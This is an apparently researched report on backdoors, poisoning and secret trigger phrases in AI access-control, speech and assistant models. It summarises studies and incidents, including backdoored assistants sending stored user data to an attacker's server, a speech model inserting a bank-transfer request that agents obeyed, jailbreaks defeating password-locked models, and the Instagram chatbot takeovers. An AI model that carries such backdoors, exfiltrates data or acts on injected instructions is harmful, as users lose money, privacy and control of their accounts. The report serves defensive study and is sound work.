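Using a language model to judge identity or permission is open to question, because ordinary software applies written rules faster and more reliably. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) proposes a neural network for permission decisions, but neither predicts nor recommends an immediate replacement of traditional methods. Some products only advise, such as a Microsoft agent that recommends whether employees should keep their access to groups and applications and leaves the decision to a human reviewer.

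Current models also vary widely in how well they apply rules. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave three models 1,215 requests from public examples of access policies. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time and approved only one forbidden request. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, so an intruder could often gain access without a backdoor. The correct answers came from the software that normally enforces such policies, so a language model was again unnecessary for these requests.

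The objection is strong where someone can write the rules down, but weaker where the decision depends on context, such as whether a command fits what the user asked for. Language models already make decisions of that kind. In the auto mode of Claude Code, a classifier model approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to review each one. According to Anthropic, it blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may still allow some risky actions, though nothing suggests that it has a backdoor. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) goes further and builds the permission decision into the language model itself.

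An agent that only gives advice can also end up making the decision, if the human reviewer approves whatever it recommends. Microsoft describes human access reviews as prone to rubber-stamping, because reviewers face long lists with little context.

#### Can an attacker influence the training?

Someone who can tamper with a company's access model might also be able to add themselves to the list of authorized users, in which case planting a backdoor would take more work and gain them nothing extra.

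People who can influence a model often can't change permissions. LLMAC started from a published model, whose supplier has no account at the company that fine-tunes it. A contractor who labels training examples may also have no administrative rights. Anyone who reads a permission list can see a new name on it, but a backdoor's trigger isn't visible in this way.

How much control the attacker needs is harder to determine. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B to score other models' answers from 1 to 5 and put a trigger in 10% of its training examples. They then measured how often answers containing the trigger received the top score.

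| What the attacker controlled | Rare word | Writing style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the examples | 1.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Text and marks | 25.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Text, marks and choice of examples | 93.8% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

An unpoisoned judge gave these answers the top mark between 0% and 13.8% of the time, so the attacks in the first row had almost no effect. Some of the poisoned judges were also not hard to spot, because they gave the same mark as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on only about a quarter of ordinary answers, compared with 42.5% for the unpoisoned judge.

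For an access model, the first row resembles an employee whose past requests end up in the training data with honest decisions attached. He would probably fail to plant a backdoor. The second row is closer to a dishonest labeller, whose success would depend heavily on the trigger. The third is closer to a dishonest supplier, who could plausibly succeed.

#### Can the trigger get into a request?

Access requests are often short records with fixed fields. If the login system fills in the user and a menu supplies the action, an intruder has nowhere to type a trigger phrase.

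Many designs give an attacker somewhere to put a trigger. The resource names in LLMAC's examples are free text, and a student might be able to name his own file. Groschupp and colleagues' design can give the model an app's description and what is on the screen, both of which the app's developer controls. Groschupp and colleagues mention that a malicious developer could hide instructions there. A trigger would be harder to notice than an instruction, because it can be an innocent-looking word. Hu and colleagues' coding agents responded to a company's name in a file path, a trigger that no filter for suspicious instructions would catch.

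A designer can close most of these routes by giving the model only values from a fixed list. That also removes much of the reason for using a language model, which is its ability to consider written explanations and unfamiliar situations. An attacker might still use an unusual combination of permitted values as the trigger.

#### Does anything check the decision afterward?

A well-built system doesn't rely on one component. The file server can keep its own list of who may open the payroll folder and refuse the contractor regardless of the model's output. In *BMA* (2026), an attack through an agent's memory succeeded 18.8% of the time, and a permission check at the point of action reduced this to 2.0%. Claude Code applies its users' fixed rules against certain actions before a request reaches the classifier, so the classifier can't overrule them.

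This is the best objection of the four, and permission checks outside the model are the main remedy discussed later. But the objection fails when those checks can't identify the actual requester. Jing and colleagues note that agents often hold broad credentials. If the file assistant opens every folder with one powerful account, the file server receives a request from that account and accepts it.

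Asking a person to confirm each decision may not help much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A second model can also be a poor check because it blocks too many lawful requests. Jing and colleagues required approval from both Qwen3.5-27B and a second reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. The combination blocked the one forbidden request that Qwen had approved, but it also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen had allowed. A company using this arrangement would soon hear complaints and might switch off the second reviewer.

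### How far the evidence goes

There appears to be no published demonstration of a planted trigger that gets an intruder past a text-based access system. The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* covers research from 2006 to the end of 2024, including systems in which a trained model replaces the written policy. Its timeline lists only one study of attacks, a 2022 study of adversarial inputs to a neural network that decides permissions. The claim that a trigger in text could forge an identity is therefore inferred from text classifiers, biometric systems and models that do similar jobs.

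The closest of those jobs is probably the guard model's, which is to decide whether a request to a chatbot is safe to answer. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a small guard model from the Llama family. With the trigger present, the share of unsafe requests that it labelled safe rose from an already high 45.03% to 82.87%, while its accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 92.7%. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) also describes attacks on language models that make decisions, with triggers in the wording of a query, in the situation itself or in documents that the model looks up.

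A supplier who controlled the training of an access model could very likely plant a similar backdoor in it. LLMAC and the judge in *BadJudge* are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B that return a brief verdict, and a trigger should be no harder to attach to "allow" or "deny" than to a mark out of five.

A wrong verdict from the model may not be enough to open a folder. The biometric experiments at least used real glasses and phone lines. For text, nobody seems to have tested whether a trigger sent through the request form opens the folder in a complete access system, with its login records, fixed rules and separate file permissions.

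## Secret phrases used deliberately as credentials

The owner of a language model can also plant a trigger on purpose and give it to people who are allowed to use something the model withholds from others. For example, a pharmacist might add a secret phrase to a question about dangerous drug combinations and get a full answer, while a member of the public asking the same question gets a refusal. The training works the same way as for a malicious backdoor, but the owner chooses the trigger and knows it is there.

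### How SudoLM trains a model to expect a key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, divided a model's knowledge into a public part and a privileged part that only holders of a key should reach. The key is a meaningless string of ten random tokens that goes in the system prompt, the block of instructions a model receives before the user's message. When they put the key in the user's message instead, the model tried to decipher it as a mixture of foreign languages.

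Liu and colleagues use preference training. For a privileged question with the key, the model learns to prefer a full answer to a refusal. Without the key, the preference is reversed. For a public question, the helpful answer is always the preferred one. Write *k* for the key, *x* for the question, *y⁺* and *y⁻* for the preferred and rejected responses, *f* for the model in training and *f*₀ for a frozen copy of it from before this training. For a privileged question with the key, training minimizes

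−log *σ*( *β* log [*f*(*y⁺* | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*y⁺* | *k*, *x*)] − *β* log [*f*(*y⁻* | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*y⁻* | *k*, *x*)] )

Each ratio measures how much more probable training has made a response. The function *σ* converts the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

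Liu and colleagues tested this on three Llama models. In one test, all medical knowledge was privileged, and the training questions came from an online forum where patients consult doctors. In the other, the models first memorized facts about 200 invented authors, and the facts about 20 of them became privileged. The published accuracy, precision and recall make it possible to work out how often each model answered a privileged question without the key:

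| Model | Medical: overall accuracy | Medical: answered without the key | Authors: overall accuracy | Authors: answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.70% | 0.8% | 96.09% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 0% | 98.13% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.80% | 0.5% | 94.75% | 11% |

The lock worked well for a whole subject but was much less reliable for selected facts. This is hard to see in the overall accuracy because only 400 of the 4,400 questions about authors were privileged questions asked without the key.

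The lock did little harm to the models' other abilities. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.2 to 63.9. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on the medical data without a lock.

To test whether a key could be guessed, Liu and colleagues tried ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). The models refused every privileged question, from which they conclude that only an exact match unlocks the models. This result is hard to reconcile with the leaks in the table, unless a wrong key makes a model more likely to refuse than no key does.

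Guessing a key at random is hopeless, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys. A random guess almost never resembles the real key, so testing with random guesses can't show how a model responds to a key that is nearly right.

Near misses did work in another experiment. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained three recent models to give dangerous advice only when a sentence in the system prompt contained a one-word password. Altered spellings and some wrong passwords also brought the advice back, even though the training had included 24 wrong passwords as examples of what to ignore. Depending on the model and subject, the most effective variant raised a danger score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.14 to 0.55 above that of the original model. Ten random tokens may be harder to match by mistake than one word, but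 it isn't safe to assume that a model compares passwords character by character, as a login program does.

### The access control task in Backdoor4Good

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four beneficial uses of triggers, including access control. They fine-tuned four models on 200 medical examples with a trigger in the system prompt and 200 without. With the trigger, the model should announce that access is granted and answer the medical question. Without it, the model should give a disclaimer and refer the user to a professional.

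The table also gives each model's accuracy at sorting film reviews, both for the version with the access trigger and for one with a trigger that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Privileged reply with trigger | Privileged reply without trigger | Film reviews, access version | Film reviews, refusal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 0% | 99% | 98% |
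| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 72% | 86% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 0% | 88% | 98% |

Li and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as marginal, but it appears larger on the film reviews for Qwen and Llama 2, whose access versions scored 14 and 10 points lower than their refusal versions. Another benchmark, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, couldn't reveal any harm because every version of every model scored 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

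Triggers can also interfere with each other. When Li and colleagues put all four in one model, Llama 3.1 and Qwen handled them almost perfectly, but the access trigger became much less reliable in Gemma. Later fine-tuning on general instructions mostly preserved the triggers, while fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. When a trigger weakened, the privileged behaviour usually stopped appearing, which inconveniences authorized users but doesn't give anyone else access.

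These success rates measure how often the model replied in the privileged style. The tests compared the correct trigger with no trigger and didn't include guesses, altered triggers or attempts to extract a medical answer by other means. They show that the trigger works as a switch, but not that it would stop a determined outsider from getting access.

### Whether the phrase is a credential

In the Backdoor4Good experiments, the model's owner controls the system prompt and end users never see the trigger. Some other part of the service must decide whose requests get the trigger, so it is an internal switch rather than a user's credential. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the prefix "AdminMode:" as an implicit identity credential, though an outsider could easily guess it.

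SudoLM is a fairer test because authorized users hold the key themselves. A good credential should stay secret, belong to one person, be revocable, resist copying and replay, and leave a record that someone can check.

SudoLM's key is hard to keep secret because it appears in readable form in the training data, in every authorized request and in any log of those requests. A login system, by contrast, can store a password as a hash, a scrambled value from which the original is hard to recover. Someone with a copy of the model's weights may also be able to recover SudoLM's key.

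An attacker may not need the key. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) built their own password-locked model, which refused mathematics questions without the password. Four automated methods of writing jailbreaks got past the refusal in 57% to 95% of attempts. *Locket* did not test SudoLM, but SudoLM's lock is also a learned refusal.

Users also share keys. Liu and colleagues use one key for all authorized users, which they acknowledge allows only two levels of access. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, gave separate keys to three roles: general use, programming and mathematics. In a small Llama model, the right key unlocked its role for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for at most 8%. Separate keys for roles are useful, but everyone in a role still shares one. Giving each employee a separate trigger would require far more triggers than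 the four that already interfered with each other in Gemma.

Liu and colleagues admit that revocation is a weakness of their scheme, since its key is fixed. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), schemes that embed a key in the training data need another round of training for every new key. A login system, by contrast, can change a password by replacing one stored value.

Anyone who sees one authorized request can copy the key and use it again. Thieves can replay ordinary passwords too, but a user normally sends a password only at login, and the session that follows can expire. A cryptographic device signs a fresh random number each time, which makes an old response useless. Khan's design also uses a fresh random number for every request, but only to scramble and restore the model's internal activity, while the user's key stays the same.

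The service can log every request that contains the key, but the log will show only that someone knew it. If the log also includes the user's account, that information comes from the login system. If the service stores full requests, anyone who can read the log can also read the key.

SudoLM's key can authorize a request without authenticating the person who makes it, much as a keypad code opens a shared door without establishing who entered it. Knowing the key is still better evidence than a bare claim to be a pharmacist.

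A phrase stored in the model's instructions instead of its weights still doesn't work like a password, because the model does the checking. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), GPT-4o's instructions contained the correct phrase and required it to reveal a fact to anyone who supplied that phrase. GPT-4o refused a user who did so, whereas a login program would have accepted the phrase every time.

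### The case for a lock inside the model

A file server can block access to a file, but a model that has learned the file's contents may repeat them in any answer. *Chain-of-Authorization* gives this as a reason to put access control inside the model, since language models have no built-in way to tell whose data they are using. Its method trains the model to reason about permissions instead of recognizing a secret phrase.

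Liu and colleagues consider two alternatives and reject both. Separate models for the public and for professionals would cost more to train and maintain. An external filter could block any answer that contains privileged knowledge, but because the model mixes privileged and public knowledge, the filter would also block answers to questions for which public knowledge would have been enough.

Training a model to recognize a trigger takes little time and data. Li and colleagues' training for the access task took about two to four minutes per model on average, with no change to the model's architecture. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen, 10 to 20 examples with the trigger were enough for almost perfect activation.

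He and colleagues show that controlling knowledge in the weights doesn't require a secret phrase. In their system, the provider identifies customers with its existing login, then attaches an adapter that makes the model refuse for each function a customer may not use. Each adapter is less than 2% of the model's size, and attaching one takes about a second per session. The jailbreak methods that defeated the password-locked model succeeded in at most 5% of attempts against this system.

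This design also worked better with several locks at once. When He and colleagues locked both mathematics and database queries with passwords, the model still scored 0.35 on mathematics without the password, down from 0.40 before any locking. With adapters, it scored zero. The cost argument for a secret phrase is therefore weak wherever the provider already has a login system and runs the model itself.

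The case for using a secret phrase as a credential is stronger for models whose weights are public, because the owner can't require a login for a copy on someone else's computer. But a phrase gives little protection there either. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that anyone with the weights of a model like SudoLM can fine-tune it to behave as if it were unlocked, without knowing the key.

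El Feghali and colleagues propose an alternative, a key that lists pairs of positions in the weights to swap, affecting about 5% of the model. A model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 invented biographies after the swaps and none before. An attacker who fine-tuned it on half of the biographies recovered none of the others, and applying a random 90% of the swaps left recall near zero. The method is more promising than a secret phrase for restricting access to models with public weights, but El Feghali and colleagues tested only models of up to 650 million parameters and offer no proof of security. The owner also has to train the model from scratch with the key, so the method is not as easy to adopt as a phrase.

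Deliberate triggers also make a model harder to audit. An inspector who finds an undocumented trigger may not be able to tell whether the owner or an attacker planted it. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, suggest using openly documented control tokens instead of hidden triggers. That would help the inspector, but a documented token isn't secret, so the service would need its own check to stop users from supplying it. That check, rather than the token, would then protect the knowledge.

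### An employee who leaves with the phrase

Suppose a hospital runs a medical assistant on its public website. Anyone can ask general questions, but 40 pharmacists know a phrase that unlocks information about dangerous drug combinations. The website has a box for the phrase and copies whatever is typed there into the system prompt. One pharmacist then leaves on bad terms, still knowing the phrase.

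Closing her staff account doesn't help, because the website doesn't check it. The hospital has to choose a new phrase, rebuild the training examples, retrain and retest the model, and give the new phrase to the other 39 pharmacists. It also has to disable the old phrase, which may stay active if the new training examples don't include it, just as malicious backdoors often survived clean training. The hospital should either start again from the unlocked model or add examples in which the old phrase leads to a refusal.

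In the meantime, the hospital could program the website to reject the old phrase, but this would lock out the remaining pharmacists and might not stop the former employee. Africa and Holmes found that their model could still be unlocked despite a filter that corrected spelling and blocked the password. If the hospital leaves the phrase active, the former employee can pass it to anyone. The unlocked information might harm people, and if the model has also learned patient records, the patients are at risk too.

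A key is easier to replace if a separate component recognizes it. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) use a special token as the key. A small gate network reads the token and selects either an adapter that reveals private data or one that conceals it. To revoke a key, the owner replaces the token and may have to retrain the gate briefly, but the base model and the adapters stay the same. A stolen key works until the owner revokes it, and the design is not meant to prevent misuse by authorized insiders.

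The hospital's task would depend on which design it had chosen:

| Design | What the hospital must change | Who could get in meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Shared phrase in the weights, as in SudoLM | The model, and the phrase that 39 people use | The former employee and anyone she tells |
| Trigger added by the service, as in Backdoor4Good | Her login account | The former employee, until the account closes |
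| Shared key token with a separate gate | The token, perhaps the gate, and the key that 39 people use | The former employee and anyone she tells |
| Key that rearranges public weights | Probably the whole model, trained from scratch | Anyone with the key and an old copy, indefinitely |
| Personal password checked outside the model | Her login account | The former employee and anyone who has her password, until the account closes |

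If each of a hospital's 40 pharmacists has a personal login, the hospital can close one pharmacist's account when she leaves without affecting the other 39, and it can look up what she unlocked before then. If the website required that login before accepting the shared phrase, closing her account would keep her out even if she remembered the phrase. The phrase would then add little protection, although the service could still use it internally to switch the model between public and privileged answers.

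## Risks to users

The people harmed by a backdoor rarely choose the model and usually can't inspect it. A stranger who enters the office under the chief executive's name harms her by impersonating her. If he then copies the personnel files, he also harms every employee whose details are in them. A third kind of victim is someone the attacker chose in advance, whose own voice or files activate the backdoor.

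Researchers have demonstrated some of these harms by testing backdoored models. Others have happened to real people when a system without a backdoor failed in a similar way. The rest are inferences about what a backdoor would do in a working system.

| Victim | Demonstrated with a backdoor | Observed, without a backdoor | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person impersonated | Models match strangers to enrolled people | Hijacked accounts and wrongful arrests | An entry log leads to a false accusation |
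| People whose data is behind the check | An assistant sends out invented personal details | Attackers gain access to private messages | An intruder reads a payroll folder |
| The person singled out | An agent makes a simulated bank transfer | No documented case found | The victim loses real money |

### The person impersonated

When the face recognition model at a door identifies a stranger as the chief executive, the lock opens and the system records the executive's name and the time. If a laptop disappears that night, the log is evidence against her. It may seem strong because a face is harder to lend than a badge. She then has to show, perhaps weeks later, that she was somewhere else.

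Investigators could easily make the problem worse by running the saved photograph through the same model. It will probably give the impersonated user's name again, because the stranger in the photograph is still wearing the trigger glasses. A colleague who looked at the photograph would see that it was someone else, but there would be no photograph to check if the system stored only names and times.

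The accusation is an inference, but a North Dakota police investigation shows how much damage a false match can do. The case involved neither a backdoor nor an access control system. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, an unknown woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards in a series of bank thefts in 2025. Police in Fargo ran the photograph from one card through Clearview AI, a face search service, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody.

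Bank records showed that Lipps had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on December 24. By then, according to her lawsuit, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. The lawsuit also alleges that she had a neck tattoo that the woman in the security footage did not have.

Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that Fargo's police chief at the time later admitted that officers had wrongly believed the software had analysed the banks' security footage, when it had only searched for the photograph on the fake card. He added that someone whose picture is on a fake card did not necessarily use it. People can misread an entry log in the same way, because a name in it means only that the model produced a match.

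Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. The harm to Lipps therefore depended on both the match and how people treated it. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a police accountability group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition match.

If a backdoored model mistakes an intruder for an executive and opens an office door, the executive might notice nothing until someone accuses her. A message to her phone each time the door opened in her name would reveal the intrusion within minutes. She could also ask the company to keep the photographs taken at the door long enough to settle a dispute. She can't prevent the false match, because she doesn't control the model or its training data.

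### The Instagram takeovers

Thousands of people lost control of their Instagram accounts in 2026 when an AI-assisted identity check failed. Meta, which owns Instagram, ran a tool called High Touch Support to help people who were locked out of their accounts. Attackers used it to reset other people's passwords. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and states that the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31.

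The incident, which was not a backdoor attack, resulted from a bug in a separate code path, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. When someone asking for help requested a password reset link by email, the system failed to check that the address belonged to the account and sent the link to whatever address the person had given. Meta maintains that the AI tool itself worked as intended.

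Press reports describe a larger role for the chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker disguised his location to appear near the account's owner and asked the chatbot to link a new email address. The chatbot sent that address a code that allowed a password reset. Both explanations may be right, since the chatbot could complete such a request only if the software behind it failed to block it.

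The reports also disagree about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* states that the attackers bypassed it entirely. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that they could request password resets even for accounts that used it, but a reset alone would not let them log in. Meta's notice to Maine's attorney general, quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), says the attacker could log in after the reset if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. The attackers supported Meta's version when they told their followers that the method failed on accounts with this protection, and they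 had no obvious reason to understate what they could do.

The figure of 20,225 is probably too high, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* calls it a minimum. Meta calls its Nebraska count of 37 people an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts, and the same reasoning should apply to the total.

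Attackers publicly impersonated some victims, posting pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and on that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed the names were worth more than half a million dollars. Users told the news site 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human through the normal support channels, so an attacker may have had time to sell a name before its owner could recover it.

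At least one victim had warning signs. Tangermann's *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) reports that Jane Wong, a security researcher, found that her password had changed without her knowledge. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* adds that she had received repeated reset attempts throughout the previous day. If Meta's notice is correct, an owner who turned on two-factor authentication after the first such message would have kept the attacker out. Meta's official explanation to affected users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), is dated June 12, eight weeks after the breach began.

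A backdoor in an account-recovery model could cause the same losses if the model decided whether an email address belonged to the account's owner. An attacker could then reuse one trigger on many accounts. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the Instagram figures measure only how many people a single faulty check can expose.

### When the proof is a face

A person can replace a leaked password but not her face or voice. How much this matters depends on what the attacker copied.

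According to The Decoder, some of the Instagram attackers used AI video generators to turn victims' public photographs into realistic selfie videos, which passed Meta's automated identity check. The claim comes from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, and Meta's notices don't mention it. If it is true, new selfies won't protect those victims, because an attacker can make another video from any photograph that is still public.

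The intruder at the office door relies on his glasses to trigger the backdoor and hasn't copied the executive's face, so enrolling new photographs of her would probably not help. Her face is still reliable evidence of her identity in any system that uses a different model. The company has to replace its model, and until then it can stop accepting her face and give her a badge. If the trigger lets an intruder pass as anyone enrolled, as Guo, Tondi and Barni's did, the company would have to switch every enrolled person to a badge.

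### People whose data is behind the check

An intruder who gets past an access check can often reach information about uninvolved people. The file assistant described earlier opened the payroll folder for a warehouse contractor who knew the trigger. That could expose the salary details and bank account numbers of everyone on the payroll. They would get no login warning, because nobody logged in as them. The first sign might be a convincing phone call from someone who knew what they earned. This example is an inference.

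The Instagram takeovers similarly put at risk both the owners of hijacked accounts and anyone who had written to them privately, because the attackers could access information including direct messages. The attackers might also have entered linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta's count covers account holders, and its user notice is addressed to them, so a person who had only sent a message might never have learned of the breach. Meta doesn't know what information the attackers read, if any.

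Personal data can also leak without an intruder passing any check, because people give their assistants permission to read it. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested this with backdoored assistants. They assumed an attacker would fine-tune an open-weight model for a particular group, such as people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and publish it for download. The assistant stores personal details from earlier conversations and can send requests to websites.

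The trigger is one or more ordinary words that a carer might use in a question about medication or support. When these words appear, the assistant reads the stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a search. It also answers the question, so the carer has little reason to suspect anything.

Zhang and Pei tested three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on questions from carers, livestreamers and students. The backdoor activated on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing the trigger. When the trigger combined two or more words, the backdoor activated on at most 0.3% of general questions. The models' scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. The experiment harmed nobody, because the leaked personal details were all invented and the assistants ran in a closed test environment.

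A longer conversation could reveal more, because the attacker's server can reply with text that leads the assistant to ask a follow-up question. For example, a remark that streaming quality varies by region may lead the assistant to ask where the user lives. Zhang and Pei estimated that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns from a user who always cooperated, but only about 0.8 if the attack had a 25% chance of continuing at each turn. The formula in their paper gives lower estimates, about five or six details even for a fully cooperative user.

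If a backdoored assistant leaked a user's data, she would see almost no sign of it in the assistant's answers. An unnecessary question about her name or location might make her suspicious, but many assistants without a backdoor ask such questions too. She can limit the damage by storing less in the assistant's memory. This also protects other people, because a carer's assistant may hold details about a patient who has never used it.

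### The person singled out

Some attackers target particular victims. The poisoned autocompleter described earlier recommended weak encryption mainly to programmers on one chosen project. An attacker can use a speech model to single out one person, because everyone who talks to it provides a sample of their voice.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, planted what they call Speaker-Activated Backdoors, which activate when a particular person speaks. The trigger is the victim's natural voice, so anything she says can activate the backdoor. The attacker has to tamper with the model's fine-tuning and needs recordings of the victim, but afterward doesn't have to play a sound, send a message or come near her microphone.

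The researchers trained the model in two phases. In the first, it learned to tell 251 speakers apart while they continued to train it on transcription. This made information about the speaker easier to use in the second phase, when they trained it on the target's recordings paired with the attacker's text. They mixed in correctly transcribed recordings of other people so that the model would behave normally for everyone else.

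The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The researchers used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a program that imitated her voice, then tested the models on real recordings from other sessions. The payload replaced her words with a fixed sentence in 90.2% of her clips with OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. For clips of other speakers from the same collection, Whisper-medium produced the sentence 1.7% of the time and Parakeet never did.

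Dench was an unusually good target. The success rate on Whisper for four other actors was between 49.9% and 67.7%. The imitated speech also raised the rate for Dench, which was 72.6% with only the two minutes of real recordings. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies cut the rate to 53.2%, so a victim who called a voice assistant by phone might be safer than one who spoke to it directly.

Some people could become accidental victims because they sound like the target. In Whisper-medium, a backdoor targeting the actor Naomi Watts activated on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were most similar to hers.

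To see whether the attack could cause a financial loss, Krčo and colleagues made the speech model add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of whatever Dench said. They then gave the transcript, as the user's instructions, to an unmodified agent that could make transfers in a simulated bank. The request appeared in 93.2% of transcripts from Whisper and 77.4% of those from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio. The table shows how often a transcript containing the request led to a transfer.

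| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper | Transcripts from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 87.5%, which does not match the detailed results. These figures leave out transcripts without the added request, so they do not measure the chance that a given sentence from the victim would lead to a transfer. If the tested transcripts were typical, that chance would be between about 38% and 77%, depending on the combination of models. Even the lowest rate would worry someone who talks to an assistant every day, since one transfer is enough to cause a loss. However, a real bank might ask for confirmation, which the experiment did not include.

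The victim could catch the fraud if the application displayed the transcript, including the added request, before the agent acted on it. Otherwise she might first notice the transfer on her bank statement. It would be difficult to prove what happened, because a support worker who tested the assistant in his own voice would probably find nothing wrong, and the saved transcript would show the victim asking for the transfer. She would need the original audio to show that she had never asked for it.

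Changing a single word could be harder for the victim to spot. In another experiment, the model added or removed a "not" in the target's sentences, and did so correctly in 35.0% of the clips where this was possible. In a doctor's dictated notes, such a change could reverse a statement about an allergy, though this harm is inferred. This backdoor was also less well hidden. On one set of ordinary recordings, the share of words the model got wrong rose from 6.7% to 19.7%, which many users would notice.

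A victim can't choose a new voice, and one who is a public figure can't withdraw every recording of it. Voice-disguising software sharply reduced activation of the backdoor in most tests. But including disguised recordings in the poisoned training data raised the attack's success rate on disguised speech to between 52.6% and 99.1%.

Whoever runs the speech model can do more, such as fine-tuning it on clean recordings to try to remove a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues tested this on two models with backdoors targeting Naomi Watts and the actor Dev Patel. In Whisper, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2.3% or less, even when the clean data contained no recordings of the target. In Qwen, one clean dataset reduced the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. Another dataset, without the targets' voices, nearly removed the backdoor for Patel but left it working on 30.2% of clips for Watts.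 The backdoor disappeared for both targets only when the clean data included their recordings, and a company could include those only if it knew who the targets were.

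## Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if one of the test inputs happens to contain the trigger. The company with the office door could photograph every employee a hundred times without learning what happens when a stranger puts on the right glasses. Text has too many possible triggers to test them all. One of Khilar's small models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 185,000 years.

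A tester may not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, but other models needed more of it. If the trigger is a writing style or an input length, the tester has no list of candidates to try. The tester also has to recognize the payload, which is hard in access control because a backdoored model's wrong "allow" looks the same as the "allow" it returns for a legitimate request.

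Defenders look for traces of a backdoor in the training data, the weights, the model's internal activity, or the inputs and outputs during use. Their options depend on whether they trained the model, downloaded it, or only rent access to it.

### Checking the training data

A company that trains its own model can look for poisoned examples before they do any harm. In a classifier's training data, a trigger tends to appear with the same label, so a program can search for words that almost always appear with one label. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, point out that this works only for classification, because a chatbot's training data has no labels to compare. The search would also miss the concealed poison described earlier, because that poison never mentions the trigger.

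*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense for face recognition in which five vision-language models, which accept both images and text, vote on whether each photograph contains a trigger. If most of them flag one, the system makes small calculated changes to the pixels until the trigger no longer works, rather than discarding the photograph. The same check runs on photographs taken at the door, and an employee flagged by mistake can still get in after the correction.

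Wahida and colleagues report that the system detected and corrected poisoned images with 100% accuracy on three standard datasets. Ordinary reading glasses might be a harder case, because a voting model that ignores glasses will miss the intruder, while one that flags all glasses will also flag much of the staff.

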